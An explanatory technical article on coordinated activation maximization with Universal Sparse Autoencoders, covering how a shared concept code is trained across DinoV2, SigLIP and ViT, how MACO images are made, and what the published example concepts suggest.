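# Coordinated activation maximization in Universal Sparse Autoencoders

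## How one concept is defined across several vision models

Coordinated activation maximization is a technique for comparing how several computer vision models represent the same visual concept. For each model, an optimizer adjusts one synthetic image until it activates the same numbered concept as strongly as possible, so a viewer can compare the images for differences. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues introduced the technique in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, released as a preprint in February 2025 and published that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They showed it on concepts such as curves, animal haunches and the faces of crowds. They present it as an application of a larger method and support it with example images, but they don't measure how well it works.

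Comparing a concept across models depends on the concept having the same number in each one. Separately trained networks have no common numbering, so the fortieth value in one network has no relation to the fortieth value in another. Most of the work in the paper goes into building a numbering that holds across models.

### Activations and sparse autoencoders

Each layer of a vision network produces numbers, called activations, as the network processes an image. The networks here are vision transformers, which divide an image into a grid of square patches and process one token for each patch. At the final layer, each token is a vector of several hundred numbers. For example, a 224 × 224 pixel image with 16 × 16 pixel patches yields 14 × 14 = 196 such vectors.

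Each position in the vector is called a neuron, and a neuron usually responds to more than one kind of thing. In CLIP, a model that matches images with text, Pach and colleagues (2025) found that a typical neuron fires for objects as unrelated as cellphones and rulers (*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*). *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual explanation: a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, provided that few of the features are present at any one time. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, so additional features must overlap with others, and a single neuron then responds to several. Mixed neurons do not prove that features overlap in this way, because a network may also store perfectly separate features along directions that do not line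 up with its neurons, as the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out. In both cases, finding a concept means looking for a direction in the space of activations rather than a single neuron.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) searches for such directions without labels. It is a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a short selection from a large dictionary of directions, then rebuilds the vector from that selection. Thasarathan and colleagues use the TopK version, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, developed for language models:

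Z = TopK(W(A − b)),  Â = ZD

Here A is the activation vector of one patch, b is an offset that the encoder subtracts, and W is the encoder's weight matrix, with one row for each dictionary entry. The product W(A − b) gives every entry a score. TopK keeps the K highest scores and sets the rest to zero, which gives the sparse code Z. The matrix D is the dictionary, with one direction per entry, and ZD adds up the directions of the active entries, each weighted by its score, to give the reconstruction Â. Training reduces the difference between A and Â. Because only a few entries can be active at once, training favors entries that capture patterns found across many patches. Earlier designs achieved sparsity by penalizing the size of the code, which also shrank every active score toward zero. TopK removes the penalty, and the researcher sets the number of active entries directly.

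In vision models, autoencoder units can respond to much more consistent sets of images than raw neurons do. Pach and colleagues scored units by how similar their strongly activating images are to one another, with a maximum score of 1. Human raters agreed with the score's ordering in 79% of comparisons. At five points in CLIP, the best original neuron scored 0.01, while the best unit of a TopK-type autoencoder eight times wider than the layer scored between 0.81 and 0.89. These scores are for the best units, not typical ones.

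A dictionary entry may not be something the network itself uses. Shi and colleagues call the entries "latents" for that reason, and they cite an experiment in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Thasarathan and colleagues call the entries concepts, and from here on "concept" means one numbered entry in a code, whether or not it matches an idea a person would recognize.

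### Training one code for several models

An ordinary SAE handles one network. A universal sparse autoencoder (USAE) gives each of M networks its own encoder and its own dictionary but makes them share a single code. Thasarathan and colleagues trained theirs on three models, DinoV2, SigLIP and ViT. One training step runs as follows:

1. Pick one model i at random.
2. Encode that model's activations for a batch of images: Z = TopK(W⁽ⁱ⁾(A⁽ⁱ⁾ − b⁽ⁱ⁾)).
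3. Decode this one code into every model's activations for the same images, each time with that model's dictionary: Â⁽ʲ⁾ = ZD⁽ʲ⁾ for j = 1, …, M.
4. Add up the errors: L = Σⱼ ‖A⁽ʲ⁾ − Â⁽ʲ⁾‖.
5. Compute the gradient of L and update encoder i and dictionary i, leaving the others as they are.

The scheme is a compromise between two alternatives. Encoding and decoding with every model at each step takes too much memory and computation, and using a random pair of models, one to encode and one to decode, converges slowly.

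Concept 3152, which corresponds to yellow in the trained USAE, shows how this pushes an index toward one meaning. Partway through training, entry 3152 of DinoV2's dictionary might already point along DinoV2's activations for yellow patches. If the next step uses ViT's encoder, and it activates entry 3152 for a patch of blue sky, DinoV2's dictionary adds its yellow direction to the reconstruction of a blue patch. This increases the error, so the gradient lowers the score that ViT's encoder gives entry 3152 on such patches. On a patch of lemon peel, activating the entry reduces the error, so the gradient raises the score. The same step also moves entry 3152 of ViT's own dictionary toward what ViT's activations have in common on the patches where the entry is active. After many such steps, alternating among the three models' encoders, all three encoders tend to activate entry 3152 on the same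 kind of patch.

Only the encoder updates push the models toward alignment. Thasarathan and colleagues do not discuss this, but it follows from their update rule. The error terms for the other models do not contain dictionary i, so its update depends only on codes from encoder i. Encoder i, however, has to produce codes that the other models' dictionaries, which are fixed for that step, can decode into those models' activations.

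An entry does not necessarily mean the same thing in every model. The loss sums the models' errors, so an entry can lower the error a lot for one model and hardly at all for the others, and the trained USAE contains such entries. The models also do not share a common direction for each entry. Zhu and Luo (2026) stress in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* that the training aligns the indexes while each model keeps its own dictionary.

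### The three models and the setup

The models differ most in their training. DinoV2 learned from unlabelled images, with a training signal for both whole images and single patches. SigLIP learned to match images with their captions. ViT learned to sort photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. A concept that appears in all three models is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of a single training method.

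Thasarathan and colleagues used final-layer activations because earlier work had found concepts easier to extract there. The code has 6,144 entries, eight times the length of the longest activation vector among the three models (768). They trained the USAE on the ImageNet training images for about three days on a single Nvidia RTX 6000 GPU, and kept the validation images for measurements and illustrations. They used the ℓ1 error, a sum of absolute differences, instead of the usual ℓ2 because they had found that it improved both the training and the interpretability of the concepts.

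Decoding one model's code into another model's activations makes sense only if their corresponding tokens cover the same part of the image. DinoV2 and ViT have a class token, which summarizes the whole image rather than a single patch. SigLIP has none, so the researchers dropped it from the other two. They also interpolated DinoV2's grid of tokens to match the 16-by-16-pixel patches of SigLIP and ViT. Finally, they standardized each model's activations, using a mean and standard deviation from 1,000 random samples, so that the model with the largest activations would not dominate the summed error.

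The concepts are local because the training works patch by patch. A heatmap highlights the patches of a real image that activate a concept, and can show quite precisely where the concept appears. The "dog face" concept, for instance, covers the face but not the eyes.

### Choosing a concept to visualize

Not all of the 6,144 entries are worth a picture. Some contribute little to any model's activations, and some are active in one model only. Thasarathan and colleagues measure the importance of concept k by its energy:

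Energy(k) = ‖E[Zₖ(x)] Dₖ‖²

A concept's energy is the squared length of the vector obtained by multiplying its dictionary vector Dₖ by its average activation over all patches x. It measures how much the concept contributes to the reconstruction on average. The average includes patches where the concept is inactive, so energy favours concepts that are active often, and a rare but distinctive concept can rank low. With dictionary vectors of equal length, a concept that fires at strength 1 on half of all patches has a hundred times the energy of one that fires at strength 5 on one patch in a hundred. This helps explain why the colours yellow and blue, which spread over wide areas of an image, are among the hundred concepts with the highest energy.

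Energy does not measure sharing. For that the researchers count fires. A concept fires in model i on a patch when its activation there exceeds a threshold τ. Let Fᵢ be the number of validation patches on which concept k fires in model i, and let pᵢ = Fᵢ / Σⱼ Fⱼ be that model's share of all the fires. The firing entropy of the concept is

FEₖ = −(1 / log M) Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

and it runs from 0, when all the fires belong to one model, to 1, when the models have equal counts. The co-fire proportion asks for more than equal counts. If Cₖ is the number of patches on which the concept fires in all M models at once, then for model i

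CFPₖ⁽ⁱ⁾ = Cₖ / Fᵢ

Some invented counts for three models, A, B and C, show how the two measures behave.

| Fires in A / B / C | Patches where all three fire | Firing entropy | Co-fire proportion in A / B / C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| 100 / 100 / 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| 150 / 150 / 0 | 0 | 0.63 | 0 / 0 / undefined |
| 234 / 33 / 33 | 33 | 0.62 | 0.14 / 1 / 1 |
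| 300 / 0 / 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 / undefined / undefined |

If an entry fires 100 times in each of the three models, each share is one third, the entropy is log 3, and dividing by log 3 gives 1. With counts of 150, 150 and 0, the entropy is log 2, and log 2 / log 3 is about 0.63. If all 300 firings are in one model, the entropy is 0. The formula uses only the counts, not the patches that the entry fired on, so equal counts do not prove that the models share a concept. An entry that fired 100 times each on grass in model A, wheels in model B and printed text in model C would score 1 even though the models had no patches in common.

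On the ImageNet validation patches, more than 1,000 of the 6,144 concepts lie at the top of the entropy scale. A second group peaks near 0.6, and few concepts fall below 0.2. Thasarathan and colleagues interpret the middle group as concepts that favour two models over the third. An even split between two models does give 0.63, but a concept that all three models share gives 0.62 when 78% of its fires are in one of them. Distinguishing the two cases requires the co-fire counts.

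Co-firing is a harder test, and the results are more modest. Over the 1,000 concepts with the highest energy, the mean co-fire proportion is 0.266 for DinoV2, 0.344 for SigLIP and 0.326 for ViT. On average, between 66% and 73% of a model's fires fall on patches where at least one of the other models does not activate the concept. This is still far more agreement than chance would give for a rare concept. If a concept fired independently on 1% of patches in each model, only 0.01% of a model's fires would be co-fires. For a concept that fires on half of all patches, chance alone gives 25%. A high co-fire proportion is therefore stronger evidence of agreement for rarer concepts, whereas ranking by energy tends to put frequent concepts first.

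Thasarathan and colleagues take DinoV2's lower figure as a sign that SigLIP and ViT share more concepts with each other. The measure does not show this directly, because its numerator counts only the patches where a concept fires in all three models. That count is the same for each model, so the lowest proportion for any one concept belongs to the model in which it fires most often. The paper does not give a count of patches shared by SigLIP and ViT alone, which would settle the question.

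Co-fire proportions also vary widely around these means. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* plots the 1,000 concepts in order of co-fire proportion, but its text and caption describe the highest values differently. The text gives a range of 50–80% for about the first 100 concepts, while the caption gives 60–80% for the first 200. It is safe to conclude that between 100 and 200 concepts have strong agreement across the models and that the proportion declines gradually after that.

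Across all concepts, the correlation between a concept's energy and its number of co-fires is 0.63, and it rises to 0.89 among concepts with at least 1,000 co-fires. Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that the most important concepts are also highly universal. However, part of the correlation probably arises because a concept that is active on many patches has a higher average activation, and therefore more energy, and also has more chances to co-fire. Comparing energy with the co-fire proportion, which is the number of co-fires divided by the number of fires, would test the claim more fairly.

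It makes sense to visualize only concepts with high energy in every model, a firing entropy near 1 and a high co-fire proportion in all three models, and to look at their heatmaps first. The optimization does not check any of this. If a concept fired 300 times in one model and never in the other two, the optimization would still return an image for each model, including the two in which no real patch had activated the concept.

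## How the images are made

Coordinated activation maximization uses each model's network and USAE encoder but not the dictionaries, because the encoder already gives the concept's activation. The optimization changes only the image, not the network or the encoder.

### One optimization per model

The procedure runs as follows:

1. Choose a concept index k, for instance the index of the curves concept.
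2. Choose a model i and start from a random image.
3. Pass the image through network i to get its final-layer activations, and pass those through encoder i to get the sparse code.
4. Read entry k of the code.
5. Compute the gradient, which gives the effect on entry k of a small change to each number that defines the image. Move all those numbers a small step in the direction that raises entry k.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 a few hundred times or more, then start again at step 2 with the next model and the same k.

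Thasarathan and colleagues write the goal for model i as

x*⁽ⁱ⁾ = argmaxₓ [ Zₖ⁽ⁱ⁾(x) − λR(x) ]

x is a candidate image, and Zₖ⁽ⁱ⁾(x) is the activation of concept k when model i processes it. R(x) is a regularizer that grows as the image looks less natural, and λ sets its weight. The argmax, x*⁽ⁱ⁾, is the image with the highest total and represents model i.

Only the choice of k links the three optimizations. DinoV2's objective contains no term from SigLIP or ViT, so nothing in it pushes the images to look alike or different. With the same settings and random seeds, the optimizations could be run at different times and produce the same three images. Any resemblance between the images therefore comes from the models, the USAE training that aligned entry k, or settings that the runs share.

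### Why the image needs a constraint

Without the regularizer, the procedure usually produces something close to static, because tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large increase in the activation. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values. If changing any one of them by a full unit would move the activation by 0.01, then shifting every value by 0.01 in the direction that raises the activation would add 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 15. That direction can differ from one pixel to the next, so the change looks like faint speckle. Speckle is high-frequency, meaning it alternates between light and dark over a few pixels. Adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes that make a network misclassify them, rely on the same sensitivity.

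The usual remedy is a penalty, and Flovik used two in *SALVE* (2025), a method for editing networks through sparse autoencoder features. An L2 penalty adds up the squares of the pixel values, which discourages extreme values, and a total-variation penalty adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which discourages speckle. Flovik also randomly padded, shifted, rescaled and rotated the image at every step, so that a pattern had to keep activating the feature when it was moved slightly. For a "golf ball" feature of ResNet-18, a convolutional network, the image changed from noise to vague circles and then to dimpled balls.

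Penalties also suppress edges and fine textures, because these are high-frequency content too, and they did not solve the problem for large modern networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, the paper that introduced MACO, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) made ten images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes with a ViT. They used a method that Olah and colleagues had published in 2017, which describes the image by its frequencies and boosts the low ones. The images still had far more high-frequency content on average than real photographs, which did not happen with older networks such as VGG.

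### Magnitude constrained optimization

Thasarathan and colleagues made all their images with MACO, which relies on the Fourier transform to rewrite an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a frequency, a direction, a magnitude r that sets how much contrast it adds, and a phase φ that sets where its light and dark bands fall. Sharp edges appear where many waves line up.

MACO fixes every Fourier magnitude at its average over a set of natural images such as ImageNet, and the optimizer changes only the phases. Fel and colleagues chose this split because people recognize objects mainly by phase. Fixing the magnitudes also halves the number of values to optimize.

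For example, suppose a detector's response to a single wave is r·cos φ, where r is the wave's magnitude, fixed at 2, and φ is its phase. At φ = 60° the response is 2 × 0.5 = 1, and moving the phase to 0° raises it to its maximum of 2. If the optimizer could also change r, the response would grow without limit. A penalty of λr² would stop the growth, but at a point that depends on λ. At φ = 0°, the total r − λr² peaks at r = 1/(2λ), which is 5 for λ = 0.1 and 50 for λ = 0.01. Fixing r removes the need to choose λ. MACO therefore replaces the penalty λR(x) in the objective with a hard constraint, which prevents the optimizer from adding an unnatural amount of high-frequency content to increase activation.

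For concept k and model i, the optimization becomes

φ*⁽ⁱ⁾ = argmax_φ E_τ [ Zₖ⁽ⁱ⁾( τ( F⁻¹(r e^{iφ}) ) ) ]

F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which turns magnitudes and phases back into an image. (The i in the exponent is the imaginary unit, not the model's number.) τ is a random alteration of the image, and E_τ is the average over these alterations. MACO takes a random crop, enlarges it to the network's input size, and adds random noise. A pattern that produces a high activation only at one exact position, or only with exact pixel values, loses that activation under these changes.

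The constraint is loose enough that a cloudy texture, made by combining natural magnitudes with random phases, satisfies it perfectly. It is also the same for every concept, so the image for a concept that responds to fine mesh is allowed no more fine detail than the image for one that responds to open sky. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative image may sometimes have to depart from the natural spectrum, for example to reveal that a network relies on a misleading cue.

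### Settings and missing details

Thasarathan and colleagues report that they followed MACO's strategy, but they do not give their settings or the number of random starts per image. Two sets of published values are available, one from the benchmark in the 2023 MACO paper and the other from the defaults in *Horama*, the PyTorch library that contains the official MACO code.

| Setting | Benchmark of Fel and colleagues | Defaults in *Horama* |
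|---|---|---|
| Steps | 256 | 1,000 |
| Learning rate | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Image size in pixels | 512 × 512 | 1,000 × 1,000 |
| Crop size | 25% of the image on average, varying widely | 20–25% |
| Added noise | uniform, from −0.1 to 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Penalty | none | 1.0 |

The benchmark used NAdam, a standard gradient-based optimizer. The library takes six crops at each step and has a penalty setting that the paper's definition of MACO does not include.

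If crops cover about a quarter of the image, the network almost never processes the whole image during optimization. An object that fills a crop fills only about a quarter of the finished image, and other copies may appear around it. Larger crops would tend to produce larger objects, so comparing object sizes across models requires using the same crop size for all of them.

The library also leaves the objective to the user, who must supply a function that returns a single number for an image. A USAE encoder does not return a single number. It gives one value of entry k for each of the image's 196 patches, and Thasarathan and colleagues do not report how they combined them. The average and the maximum can favour quite different images, as two invented cases show:

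| Activations of entry k | Maximum | Average | 0.3 × maximum + 0.7 × average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 on one patch, 0 on the other 195 | 10 | 0.05 | 3.04 |
| 2 on all 196 patches | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Maximizing the average activation favors images that repeat the concept everywhere, while maximizing the highest activation favors images with one intense spot. The weighted mixture in the last column comes from *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* by Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), who used it to visualize features of another vision model. They found it more stable than the maximum alone and less prone to repetitive textures.

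TopK creates another difficulty. Thasarathan and colleagues do not discuss it, so this explanation is inferred from the design of their encoder. TopK sets entry k to zero on any patch where it is not among the K highest scores. A small change to the image leaves it at zero, so the gradient is zero and the optimizer has no direction to follow. The encoder's ReLU, which replaces negative scores with zero, has the same effect. A random starting image may well not activate a rare concept on any patch, in which case the optimization cannot make progress.

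The simplest solution is to read the score of entry k before the ReLU and TopK. This score and its gradient differ from those of the encoder's output only on patches where the entry would be zero. After optimization, the researcher should run the full encoder on the image to confirm that entry k is among the top K. Alternatively, the researcher can try random starts until one activates the concept, or start from the phases of a real photograph that activates it. Random starts are safer for a comparison because a photograph's layout may carry over into the result.

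*SALVE* avoids both difficulties. Flovik's autoencoder takes one vector for the whole image, so there are no patches to combine. Its encoder is purely linear, so a gradient always reaches the image.

The researcher must repeat the standardization, class token removal and interpolation from the USAE training in a way that lets gradients pass through. The encoder's batch normalization, which rescales each score, should use the averages stored during training. Otherwise, the score for one image would depend on the other images in the batch.

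### What people learn from MACO images

Fel and colleagues tested whether MACO images help people predict a network's behaviour. In September 2023 they recruited 191 people online and analysed the answers of 174, after excluding 17 who scored significantly below chance. In each trial a participant saw two copies of one photograph, with a square covering a different part of each, and judged which copy would activate a given unit more. One group saw only the photographs. The other groups also saw images made for that unit with the 2017 Fourier method, MACO, or MACO plus a transparency mask that fades out the areas the optimization changed least. Every participant judged units from VGG16, ResNet50 and a ViT.

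The odds of a correct answer were about 2.5 times as high with plain MACO images as with no images, and about twice as high with masked MACO images. Compared with the older Fourier images, the odds were 1.9 times as high with plain MACO images and 1.5 times as high with masked ones. The Fourier images gave no significant improvement over no images. The ViT was the hardest network to interpret, with odds of a correct answer about 40% lower than for ResNet50.

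The result is encouraging for coordinated activation maximization, but the task was made easier by using only output units for named classes, such as broccoli, computer mouse and cowboy boot. A USAE concept has no name and may correspond to a texture or an arrangement that is hard to describe. All three models in the USAE are also vision transformers, the type that participants found hardest.

MACO makes images look more natural but lowers the activation they reach. Fel and colleagues measured this while visualizing classes of FlexiViT, a variant of ViT, by removing first the crops and then the noise. The average response of the target class was about 5.1 with both, 8.2 without the crops, and 11.7 without either. The images also moved further from real photographs, with a standard distance measure rising from 208 to 324. A MACO image is therefore the strongest input the optimizer found under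 restrictions that favour natural-looking results, and other inputs can activate the concept more strongly.

### Sampling images instead of maximizing

In work published in May 2026, Zhou and colleagues object to maximization itself because the single best image can be untypical of what a feature usually responds to. For example, if a biased coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but a typical sequence has about 600 heads and nobody will ever see the all-heads one. Images have far more than 1,000 dimensions, so the gap between the best image and a typical one can be very large.

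One example comes from DINOv3, a successor to DinoV2. At moderate activation, images for one feature showed green surfaces with line markings, like a tennis court. At high activation, they consistently showed a tennis ball, while the surroundings varied. Someone who saw only the maximum would call it a ball feature and miss the court. In a comparison across models, two networks could both respond to courts and balls but still produce different pictures, because courts gave the higher peak in one network and balls in the other.

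Their alternative, EnergyDPS, draws images at random from a distribution that favours the feature:

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β s(x))

Here p(x) is the probability of image x under a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step, and s(x) is the activation of the feature. The number β sets the strength of the preference for high activation. At β = 0, the method produces ordinary images. At β = 1, an image that is 100 times less probable than another under the diffusion model needs an activation about 4.6 higher to be equally likely to be generated, since e^4.6 is about 100.

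Generation starts from pure noise. At each step, the diffusion model predicts the finished image, and the vision model and its autoencoder compute the feature's activation for that prediction. The gradient of that activation then shifts the noisy image toward a stronger activation before the next step. The diffusion model needs no extra training, and repeated runs produce different images.

Zhou and colleagues compared MACO and EnergyDPS on 100 random features from a middle layer of DINOv3, taken from a transcoder, a variant of the SAE. The two methods reached similar average activations (16.5 for MACO and 16.2 for EnergyDPS). Raters saw four images per feature without knowing the method, and scored from 1 to 4 how clearly the images shared a concept. The reported human average was 1.92 for MACO (roughly "a weak or vague hint") and 2.92 for EnergyDPS (roughly "reasonably visible"). Two AI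 raters also preferred EnergyDPS.

The size of this advantage is uncertain. There were only four human raters, and one of them gave MACO 1.02 and EnergyDPS 3.57. The other three averaged 2.35 and 2.65, a much smaller difference. The averages across all four raters, 2.02 and 2.88, also differ slightly from the published figures. More seriously, Zhou and colleagues describe their MACO baseline as optimizing pixels directly for 1,000 steps, but MACO by definition optimizes only phases. If the description is accurate, they compared EnergyDPS with a different and probably noisier method. The raters also judged only how clear the images were, whereas participants in the 2023 study had to predict what the feature would respond to.

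EnergyDPS is also slower, taking 96 seconds per image on an Nvidia H100 GPU compared with 48 for the MACO baseline, and it needs almost twice the memory. It is biased toward natural-looking images, which Zhou and colleagues acknowledge could hide unnatural patterns that the vision model responds to. When they swapped in a diffusion model trained only on faces, one of their two image-quality scores fell from 0.58 to 0.48, while the other barely changed. Fel and colleagues had rejected learned image generators in 2023 for the related reason that a viewer cannot tell whether a detail comes from the network under study or from the generator. In a coordinated comparison, the same generator would add details to every model's images, which could make the models look more alike than they are.

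## What the images show about DinoV2, SigLIP and ViT

Thasarathan and colleagues use the images to find what is consistent and what diverges in the models' versions of one concept. On the project page, they emphasize the differences, writing that the images reveal the different ways each model encodes the concept. The paper presents the results in panels, each with one optimized image per model beside ImageNet photographs with heatmaps, in which brighter green marks stronger activation.

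The evidence is limited. The paper names eight shared concepts with coordinated images, out of 6,144 entries in the code. It does not explain how the researchers chose these eight, and it gives no numerical score for the images. The researchers also found a small percentage of concepts uninterpretable, but none of those are among the eight.

### What each kind of picture can reveal

Real photographs show the variety of things that activate a concept, including those that activate it only weakly, while an optimizer usually returns one extreme case. But photographs do not separate what activates a concept from what tends to appear alongside it. If most photographs of dry grass also contain birds, a viewer cannot tell whether the grass or the birds activate the concept. Optimization favors adding a bird only if the bird raises the activation. *Feature Visualization* (2017), the article behind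 the older Fourier method, makes both points.

One of the article's examples, a neuron in the convolutional network GoogLeNet, shows why a reader needs both kinds of picture. The first optimized image contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the neuron detected the top of a dog's head. The researchers then optimized several images at once, adding a term to the objective that rewarded differences between them. Some of these images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, so fur texture became the better guess. Real photographs that activated the neuron broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture close to dog fur.

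Real photographs may be better than synthetic images for predicting what a network will respond to. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), participants saw reference images for a feature of a convolutional network, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. They were right 92% of the time with real reference images, far more often than with synthetic images made by the 2017 method, and they were also faster and more confident. The 2023 study of MACO had no group with real reference images, so it does not show whether MACO closes this gap.

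A USAE heatmap shows where a concept is active, but the cause of the activation may lie elsewhere in the photograph. In vision transformers, self-attention lets each token take in information from the other tokens, so by the final layer the activation on one patch can depend on something far away from it. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, traced the activations of SAE features in CLIP back to the image patches that caused them. The resulting maps frequently differed from the ordinary heatmaps. A "roaring face" feature, for instance, needed eyes and a nose as well as an open mouth.

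### The published examples

The concepts range from simple shapes to groups of faces. Their names are the researchers' own labels.

| Level | Concept | Common to the three models | Reported difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic shapes | Curves | Curved lines | Larger scale for DinoV2, which also responds more strongly to large curves |
| Basic shapes | Crosses | Crossing lines | Larger scale for DinoV2 |
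| Textures and simple objects | Brown grass | Grass texture | Larger scale for DinoV2; birds in some models' images |
| Textures and simple objects | Round objects | Rounded forms | Larger scale for DinoV2 |
| Objects and viewpoints | Objects from above | A view from overhead | None |
| Objects and viewpoints | Keypads | Keypad-like patterns | None |
| Parts and groups | Animal haunches | The hindquarters of an animal | None |
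| Parts and groups | Faces in crowds | Several faces together | None |

Agreement on curves and crosses is the least surprising, since almost any photograph contains edges that bend or meet. The higher-level concepts are more interesting because the three training methods encourage them in such different ways. ViT shares a haunch concept with the other two models, even though it learned from ImageNet labels, which only name whole animals. "Objects from above" groups things by camera angle, which is not an ImageNet category either.

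The keypad images are harder to interpret. A keypad is a grid of similar buttons, so an optimized image that looks like one may come from a concept for keypads or from a concept for regular grids. MACO's small crops add to the ambiguity by encouraging repetition. Testing the concept on photographs of window panes and waffles would help distinguish the two, because a concept specific to keypads should stay inactive on them.

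Some agreement is also expected, because USAE training favours shared entries and the researchers chose examples to illustrate the result. The panels show that recognizable shared concepts exist at several levels, but not how common they are.

### The larger scale of DinoV2's patterns

The low- and mid-level patterns appear at a much larger scale in DinoV2's images than in SigLIP's and ViT's. Thasarathan and colleagues call the difference interesting but do not propose a cause. They report it for a group of concepts, so it is unlikely to be an accident of a single optimization. But the group has only about four concepts, and nobody measured the size of the patterns. The image settings or the resizing of DinoV2's token grid could also produce a difference in scale.

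The researchers also report that DinoV2 activates the curves concept more strongly than the other models do, particularly for larger curves. The comparison between large and small curves is more useful than the comparison between models, because each model has its own encoder and a higher number for DinoV2 need not mean a stronger response to the concept. Taking a ratio within each model avoids some of this problem. Suppose the concept's activation reached 8 on large curves and 4 on small ones in DinoV2, but 3 on both in SigLIP. DinoV2's ratio would be 2 and SigLIP's 1, and multiplying all of one model's activations by a constant would change neither ratio.

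The paper does not give such ratios. If they were consistent across many real photographs, they would support the scale difference without relying on the optimizer.

### Birds in the images for brown grass

The "brown grass" concept is the clearest published case of an optimized image showing something that the heatmaps had not suggested. In the real photographs, the highlighted patches lie on grass, but some of the three models' optimized images also contain birds. Thasarathan and colleagues take this as a sign that animals also influence the concept's activation.

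In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) optimized images for an image classifier's "dumbbell" class and found muscular arms attached to the dumbbells. They suggested that the network might never have been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it. A similar association between birds and dry grass is plausible, since ImageNet includes many bird species, often photographed on the ground.

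The heatmaps do not rule this out, because a bird could raise the activation on the grass around it. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) describes a feature labelled "Despair" whose activation peaked on an irrelevant patch of background. The researchers traced the activation to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. The USAE uses the final layer, and the article notes that later layers are harder to interpret in this respect because attention has mixed more context into every token.

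At least three hypotheses fit the pictures. A bird may add to the activation of the grass patches. Alternatively, the concept may respond to any streaky brown texture, including plumage. It is also possible that birds have no effect and that the ones in the images are by-products of the optimization. Two kinds of real photograph would help to tell these apart:

| Photograph | If birds add to the activation of grass | If the concept is a streaky brown texture | If birds have no effect |
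|---|---|---|---|
| A white bird on brown grass, compared with the same grass without it | Grass patches become more active | Grass patches stay the same | Grass patches stay the same |
| A streaked brown bird on snow | Little or no activation without grass | The bird's patches are active | No activation |

The first comparison works best with one photograph and a copy edited to remove the bird, because two separate photographs would also differ in light and background. Replacing the bird with a white stone of the same size would test whether any object has the same effect. Replacing it with a dog or a deer would test the wider claim about animals, since the published images show only birds. Here too, the researcher should read the concept's score before TopK to avoid missing a small contribution from the bird.

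The same test is needed for all three models. If the birds reflect a real difference between the models, removing a bird should lower the activation in those whose optimized images contain birds, and lower it less or not at all in the others.

Han and colleagues' method can check this without editing the photograph. It scores every patch by its contribution to the concept's activation on one grass patch. High scores for the bird's patches would favour the first hypothesis. Han and colleagues tested the method's rankings by inserting patches into an image, and the highly ranked patches restored or suppressed a feature more effectively than the patches with the highest activation.

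### Concepts found mainly in one model

Thasarathan and colleagues searched for concepts specific to one model by selecting entries with low firing entropy. A score of 0.2 means one model accounts for roughly 95% of the firings. In a summary for general readers, they connect this search to the practical aim of learning which architectural and training choices lead to better visual representations.

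SigLIP's examples combine pictures with writing. One concept fires on star shapes and also on the word "star", or even some of its letters, on a bottle cap and a sign. A second fires on musical instruments and music notes, and a third on the letter C. For each, the researchers report that the optimized image contains both the physical thing and printed text. (The paper's text and caption give these concepts conflicting numbers, so anyone repeating the work should identify them from their heatmaps.)

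The researchers attribute these concepts to SigLIP's training on images and captions. The USAE used activations only from SigLIP's image network, so the connection between words and objects must already be present there. The star is the best evidence, because the printed word looks nothing like the shape. The letter C is weaker evidence, because a printed C is both the object and the text. But a photograph of a bottle cap may show both the word "star" and the shape, and attention could then carry information from one to the other. A sign with the word "star" and no star shape would be a better test.

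DinoV2's examples concern space and geometry, and the paper illustrates them with heatmaps on real photographs:

- Two concepts follow edges and surfaces toward a vanishing point, one to the right and one to the left.
- One fires on groups of objects at different depths, and another on surfaces that slope uphill in the background.
- Two respond to scenes viewed at an angle, again one for each direction.
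- Three pick out parts of solid shapes, namely the top face of a box, the corners of box-like objects and the brim of a dome.

Optimized images would also help with these concepts. Photographs with strong perspective often show roads, corridors or railway tracks, so heatmaps alone cannot fully show whether a concept responds to converging lines or to the places where they usually occur.

Thasarathan and colleagues point to two parts of DinoV2's training as explanations. In self-distillation, a student network learns to match a teacher network's output for a different crop of the same photograph. They believe this encourages consistent geometry across viewpoints. In masked image modelling, the student learns to predict the teacher's tokens for patches hidden from it. Masked image modelling is easier to connect to perspective, because extending a visible edge is a good way to predict a hidden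 patch further along it. The self-distillation explanation is incomplete, because two crops of one photograph share the same camera position. The researchers also describe the concepts for angled scenes as view-invariant, but different concepts fire for left-angled and right-angled scenes, so they distinguish between views. Training otherwise identical models with and without each objective would test both explanations.

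Later work supports the existence of such concepts. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) studied DINO, the model family that includes DinoV2, by perturbing the concepts most relevant to estimating depth from a single image. These fell into three main groups: perspective lines and converging structures, shadows and soft changes in lighting, and abrupt changes in texture. Some mixed several of these cues.

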